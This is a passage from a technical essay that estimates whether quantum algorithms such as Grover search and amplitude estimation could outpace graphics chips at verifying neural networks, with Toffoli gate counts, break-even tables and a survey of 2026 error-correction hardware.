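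The distance d of a code is the smallest number of physical errors that can change the stored value without triggering a check. A code of distance 7 can correct any three errors. If the physical error rate p is below a threshold p_th, the logical error rate is proportional to (p/p_th)^((d+1)/2). If p is a twelfth of p_th, each increase of d by 2 makes logical errors 12 times rarer.

Some logical gates need much more time and many more qubits than others. The Hadamard gate and the CNOT gate, which flips one qubit if another is 1, need relatively little of either, but no combination of them can compute "a and b". The Toffoli gate computes it by flipping a third qubit, which starts at 0, if the first two are both 1. Error-corrected machines usually build a Toffoli by preparing a special "magic" state in a separate block of qubits, called a factory, and then using it up. *Focus beyond quadratic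 speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage* (Babbush, McClean and colleagues, 2020) estimates that each Toffoli takes about 170 microseconds on superconducting qubits with one factory. Estimates therefore often count only the Toffolis.

### Turning the network into a reversible circuit

Quantum gates are reversible, so a circuit can't overwrite an old value with a new one. It has to write each result into fresh qubits, and a query to a network takes three stages:

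1. Compute the layers in order, keeping every intermediate result.
2. Flip the sign of the amplitude if the final class violates the specification.
3. Run stage 1 backwards, which resets the intermediate results to 0.

Engineers call the last stage uncomputing. Without it, leftover activations would ruin the interference in Grover's search. The two Hadamard gates from the first section show how this happens. They return a qubit to 0 because two contributions cancel. If a CNOT between the gates copies the qubit's value into a second qubit and leaves it there, the two contributions go with different values of the second qubit. They then can't cancel, so the first qubit comes out as 0 or 1 at random.

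Uncomputing roughly doubles the number of operations. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (Gidney, 2025) describes a factoring method that avoids this by measuring the output once, at the end of a long calculation. Grover's search can't measure the output between rounds because it has to reuse the same superposition in every round.

### One query to a small network

A network with 784 inputs (a 28 × 28 image), hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, and 10 classes needs 784 × 64 + 64 × 32 + 32 × 10 = 52,544 multiplications per run. Li and colleagues used hidden layers of the same sizes in their MNIST experiments.

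For two 8-bit numbers held in qubits, the circuit in Litinski (2024), *Quantum schoolbook multiplication with fewer Toffoli gates*, takes 99 Toffolis, or 44 if it keeps only the last 8 bits of the product. A round figure of 80 gives 4.2 million Toffolis for the network, and uncomputing doubles this to 8.4 million. (The earlier estimate of 300 gates per weight counted every logic gate, including the cheap ones.)

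*Disentangling Hype from Practicality* (Hoefler, Häner and Troyer, 2023) assumes 10 microseconds per logical gate for a quantum computer that might exist in the coming decades. If the Toffolis run one after another at that speed, a query takes 84 seconds. A graphics chip that processes many inputs at once and performs ten trillion multiplications a second needs an average of 5 nanoseconds per input. This rate is modest, since the paper puts a chip like Nvidia's A100 at 195 trillion 16-bit operations a second.

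A search through N inputs takes N × 5 nanoseconds classically and about √N × 84 seconds with Grover's algorithm. The times are equal when √N = 84/(5 × 10⁻⁹), or about 17 billion queries. By then each computer has been running for

84²/(5 × 10⁻⁹) seconds, or about 45,000 years.

At that point N is about 2⁶⁸. For any smaller search, the graphics chip finishes first.

Amplitude estimation has the same problem. In the earlier example, with a failure probability of 10⁻⁶, sampling needed about 10⁸ runs and amplitude estimation about 10⁴ queries, up to constants. That many runs take half a second on the graphics chip, while the queries take ten days on the quantum computer. Quantum tree search does worse, because needing √(Td) steps multiplies the break-even time by the depth d. For a depth of 50, it breaks even after 2.2 million years, assuming that bounding a node takes no more work than running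 the network.

### Changing the assumptions

The break-even time is proportional to the square of the query time, so it depends strongly on gate speed. Kang, Cowtan and colleagues (2026), in *On Reaction Depth and Fast Fault-Tolerant Boolean Logic*, expect logical clock speeds between 1 kilohertz and 1 megahertz. The table uses the fast end of that range and the estimates of Babbush and colleagues.

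| Time per Toffoli | Basis | One query | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 ms | trapped ions, Babbush and colleagues | 40 hours | 130 billion years |
| 170 µs | superconducting, one factory, Babbush and colleagues | 24 minutes | 13 million years |
| 10 µs | Hoefler and colleagues | 84 seconds | 45,000 years |
| 1 µs | fastest clock in Kang and colleagues | 8.4 seconds | 450 years |
| 14 ns | needed for a break-even in one month | 0.11 seconds | 1 month |

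For a quantum computer to break even within a month, each query would have to run about 740 times faster than the estimated 84 seconds. To do so against 1,000 graphics chips, each query would have to take 3.6 milliseconds, about 23,000 times faster than the estimate.

The break-even time also depends on the classical hardware used for comparison. It falls to 13 years against a single processor core that does one multiplication per clock cycle, which takes 17 microseconds per input. But each input can be checked separately, so the search is easy to divide among chips, and the break-even time would rise to 45 million years against 1,000 graphics chips.

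Changes to the arithmetic have a smaller effect. The break-even time is about 14,000 years with 44 Toffoli gates per multiplication, and about 130,000 years with an older circuit that needs 136.

### Why the degree of the speedup matters

Babbush and colleagues derived the general rule. Suppose a quantum algorithm needs M queries where a classical one needs Mᵏ, each quantum query takes t_Q, each classical one t_C, and parallel hardware makes the classical side S times faster. The break-even time is then

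t_Q × (S × t_Q/t_C)^(1/(k−1)).

For a quadratic speedup, k is 2 and the whole ratio of speeds counts. For a quartic speedup, k is 4 and only its cube root counts. Applied to the 84-second query, the formula gives:

| Speedup | Against one graphics chip | Against 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 45,000 years | 45 million years |
| Cubic | 4 months | 11 years |
| Quartic | 2.5 days | 25 days |

Babbush and colleagues applied the rule to a deliberately easy case, a query of only 100 Toffoli gates. With a quadratic speedup, a quantum computer would overtake one processor core after 2.4 hours, but would need about a year to overtake 3,000 cores. They also estimated that a quantum version of simulated annealing would take 320 days to overtake a single core, because each quantum query takes 0.44 seconds and the classical step takes 7 nanoseconds. They concluded that quadratic speedups will not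 give an advantage on early error-corrected machines unless error correction improves greatly.

Hoefler and colleagues asked how much work each query could contain if a quantum computer had to beat a single special-purpose chip within about two weeks. They assumed 10,000 logical qubits, with gates running on all of them at once. With a quadratic speedup, the limit is 0.2 of a 16-bit multiplication per query. It rises to 45,800 operations for a cubic speedup and 2.8 million for a quartic one. The 52,544 multiplications of our network would slightly exceed the cubic limit but be well within the quartic one.

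Later work has mostly agreed. *Quantum algorithm for credit valuation adjustments* (2021), a study of a financial calculation, was less pessimistic because it used better circuits, but it still found an advantage only at large scales. *Kardashev scale Quantum Computing for Bitcoin Mining* (2026) cites two further analyses, of Grover search and of attacks on lattice problems, that found quadratic speedups impractical. Similar hardware could be far more useful for problems with larger speedups. According to *Quantum-classical crossover in fault-tolerant quantum dynamics simulation* (2026), a machine with 370,000 physical qubits could simulate a chain of 100 interacting quantum sites in about two hours, while the classical method would take about 100 years.

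Black-box search can't speed up verification more than quadratically. The most relevant proposal for a larger speedup is in *Practical advantage beyond the quadratic speedup limit with fully-quantum walks* (Incudini and Mazzola, 2026). Its algorithm draws samples from the low-energy states of an Ising model, which is another way of writing a QUBO. Classical samplers propose a small random change and then accept or reject it. The new algorithm instead generates proposals by simulating a quantum system, which explores the states faster, and adds the usual quadratic speedup. The paper estimates a sixth-power reduction in queries and a break-even time of less than a day, compared with about 1,000 years for earlier quantum walks.

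This is encouraging for quantum optimisation in general, but it is weak evidence of a speedup for verification. Incudini and Mazzola get their classical query counts by fitting results from models with 3 to 10 spins and extrapolating to much larger ones. Their timings for graphics chips leave out stronger classical strategies such as parallel tempering. The models also have random couplings between all pairs of spins, while a verification QUBO has couplings set by the network and by large penalty terms, and nobody has tested whether the speedup holds for such QUBOs.

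### Could faster error correction close the gap?

A quantum computer could compute many of the network's multiplications at the same time. By Hoefler and colleagues' accounting, an 8-bit multiplier with its own factories takes up about 460 logical qubits. Running 740 of them in parallel would cut the break-even time to a month but require about 340,000 logical qubits, or about 660 million physical ones. If the classical computer also used 740 graphics chips instead of one, the break-even time would go back up to about 60 years.

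Newer designs may need far less hardware. *The Fast for the Curious* (2025) found that, for its applications, running gates in parallel shortens the calculation by a larger factor than it increases the number of qubits. *Accelerating Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation with Good qLDPC Codes* (Zhang, Zhu and Li, 2025) describes faster operations on a family of codes that pack many logical qubits into each block. Kang and colleagues proved that a circuit for any Boolean function can run in a fixed number of steps, however complicated the function. But a function of n bits may need about 2ⁿ extra qubits, so the method is practical only for small pieces of a network. It also leaves unwanted values in some of those qubits, and a Grover search would still have to clear them.

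So far, estimates have improved more in the number of qubits needed than in speed. In 2019 Gidney and Ekerå estimated that factoring a 2,048-bit RSA number would take 20 million physical qubits and eight hours. Gidney's 2025 estimate needs under a million qubits, but the running time rises to just under a week. Babbush and colleagues estimated 170 microseconds for a Toffoli gate, and thought that even a thousandfold improvement would probably take a significant breakthrough. A 14-nanosecond Toffoli gate would be about 12,000 times faster than theirs. *Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms* also considers it unlikely that quantum operations will become faster than classical ones, so any advantage has to come from needing fewer operations.

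### Cheaper arithmetic and smaller networks

Multiplication circuits have little room left to improve. *Efficient Simulation of Pre-Born-Oppenheimer Dynamics on a Quantum Computer* (2026) argues that the standard method is unlikely to get below about n² Toffolis for two n-bit numbers. But a trained network's weights are known in advance, and *Compilation of Fault-Tolerant Quantum Heuristics for Combinatorial Optimization* (2020) explains that multiplying by a known number takes only one addition for each of its nonzero bits. An 8-bit weight has about four nonzero bits on average, so the product takes about 32 Toffolis, plus those needed to add it to the running total. If this halved the overall count, the break-even would fall to about 11,000 years.

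Binary networks need even fewer Toffolis, because multiplying by a known weight of +1 or −1 takes none and adding up the results takes roughly one per weight. A binary network of the same shape would need about 105,000 Toffolis per query, or one second. But classical chips also handle single bits very fast. At the A100's peak rate of about 5,000 trillion binary operations a second, the break-even time is still about 3,300 years.

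A quantum computer might help most when the network is small but the property takes very long to check, as with a controller that must fail less than once in 10²⁰ runs. Suppose the controller has 1,000 weights, so that each quantum query takes 1.6 seconds. Estimating a failure probability of 10⁻²⁰ to within 10% would take about 30,000 years with plain sampling on one graphics chip, and about 5,000 years with amplitude estimation on the quantum computer. Both are too slow to be useful, and importance sampling or a classical proof might settle the question sooner.

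A property can also be slow to verify because each check is a long simulation in which every step depends on the one before. A classical computer can't speed up a single check of this kind by running it in parallel, but it can still check different inputs at the same time. Hoefler and colleagues considered a scenario they called extremely unrealistic, in which the classical chip does only one operation per clock cycle. Even then, a query could contain only a few thousand 16-bit operations.

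### Hardware in late 2026

Quantinuum's Helios, a trapped-ion machine with 98 qubits, has some of the best published error rates. *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold* (Lavasani, Reed and colleagues, 2026) reports how often a logical qubit failed per round of checks when stored in codes of three sizes.

| Distance | Physical qubits | Logical errors per round |
|---|---|---|
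| 3 | 13 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 5 | 37 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 7 | 73 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |

The last figure is based on three failures in 29,000 runs, so it could easily be off by a factor of two. Two-qubit logical gates at distance 5 failed about 7 times in 100,000, compared with 95 times without encoding. These were all gates that don't need magic states. A Toffoli gate needs magic states whose errors shrink as the code grows, which Lavasani and colleagues say they have still to demonstrate.

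The 45,000-year search would use about 10¹⁷ Toffoli gates. If each step in code distance kept cutting the error rate 12-fold, a logical qubit that fails less than once in 10¹⁷ rounds would need a distance of 29 and about 1,260 physical qubits. Holding the image and the hidden activations at 8 bits each takes about 7,000 logical qubits, so the machine would need at least 9 million physical qubits, not counting the factories.

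Helios also takes longer per round of checks than the 0.1 milliseconds that the first table assumes for trapped ions. Lavasani and colleagues tested neural-network decoders that took 0.2 to 0.5 milliseconds per round, which they describe as an order of magnitude faster than Helios produces the data. A round of checks must therefore take several milliseconds.

Arithmetic on encoded qubits is at a very early stage. In *Below-threshold execution of fault-tolerant ripple-carry addition*, Nelson, Landahl and Baczewski (2026) added numbers of up to five bits on Helios. Their codes can detect errors but not correct them, so they discarded every run in which a check failed. Encoding improved the results for numbers of up to three bits. At five bits, where the circuit has 10 Toffolis, only about 1% of the runs passed every check.

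Announced results with logical qubits often rely on discarding runs in this way, which makes them hard to compare. Ivezic (2026), in *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection*, makes this point about the 30 logical qubits that the company Infleqtion encoded in 80 atoms. *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity* (2026) describes a superconducting processor that ran a circuit with 314 T gates on 64 qubits encoded in 76 physical ones. Four T gates can make one Toffoli. Discarding flawed runs cut the gate error rates about tenfold. Rojas (2026), in *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes*, reports a larger version by IBM and the University of Chicago, with 70 logical qubits and 468 T gates.

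According to Quantum.world's *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026* (2026), Quantinuum and JPMorganChase have also run two algorithms from the earlier sections, HHL and QAOA, on encoded qubits. The QAOA runs used up to 12 logical qubits. The experiments did not establish fault tolerance for the full computation.

In its June 2025 roadmap, IBM aimed for 200 logical qubits and 100 million gates by 2029, and for 2,000 logical qubits and a billion gates by 2033. A hundred million gates would cover at most 12 queries to our network, and 200 logical qubits could not hold the 64 activations of its first hidden layer. *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) forecasts early practical advantages at 10⁶ to 10⁹ operations and broad ones at 10⁹ to 10¹². The break-even search would need about 100,000 times as many operations as the top of that range.

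### Which quantum advantages are real

Aaronson argued in *NISQ and quantum supremacy did not fail*, a blog post from July 2026, that experiments without full error correction have clearly outperformed classical simulation for about two years. In these experiments, a quantum computer runs a random circuit and outputs samples. Their main drawback is that checking the samples directly seems as hard for a classical computer as producing them.

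Aaronson also named two strong candidates for verifiable quantum advantage: a Google experiment that measures how a disturbance spreads through a quantum system, and a set of simulations, on Quantinuum and Google machines, of electrons moving on a two-dimensional grid. Both tasks are about quantum physics, so a classical computer has to imitate the quantum one, whereas a neural network already runs easily on a classical chip. In Aaronson's view, commercial usefulness "simply isn't there yet at all", and the real goal is still a scalable error-corrected machine.
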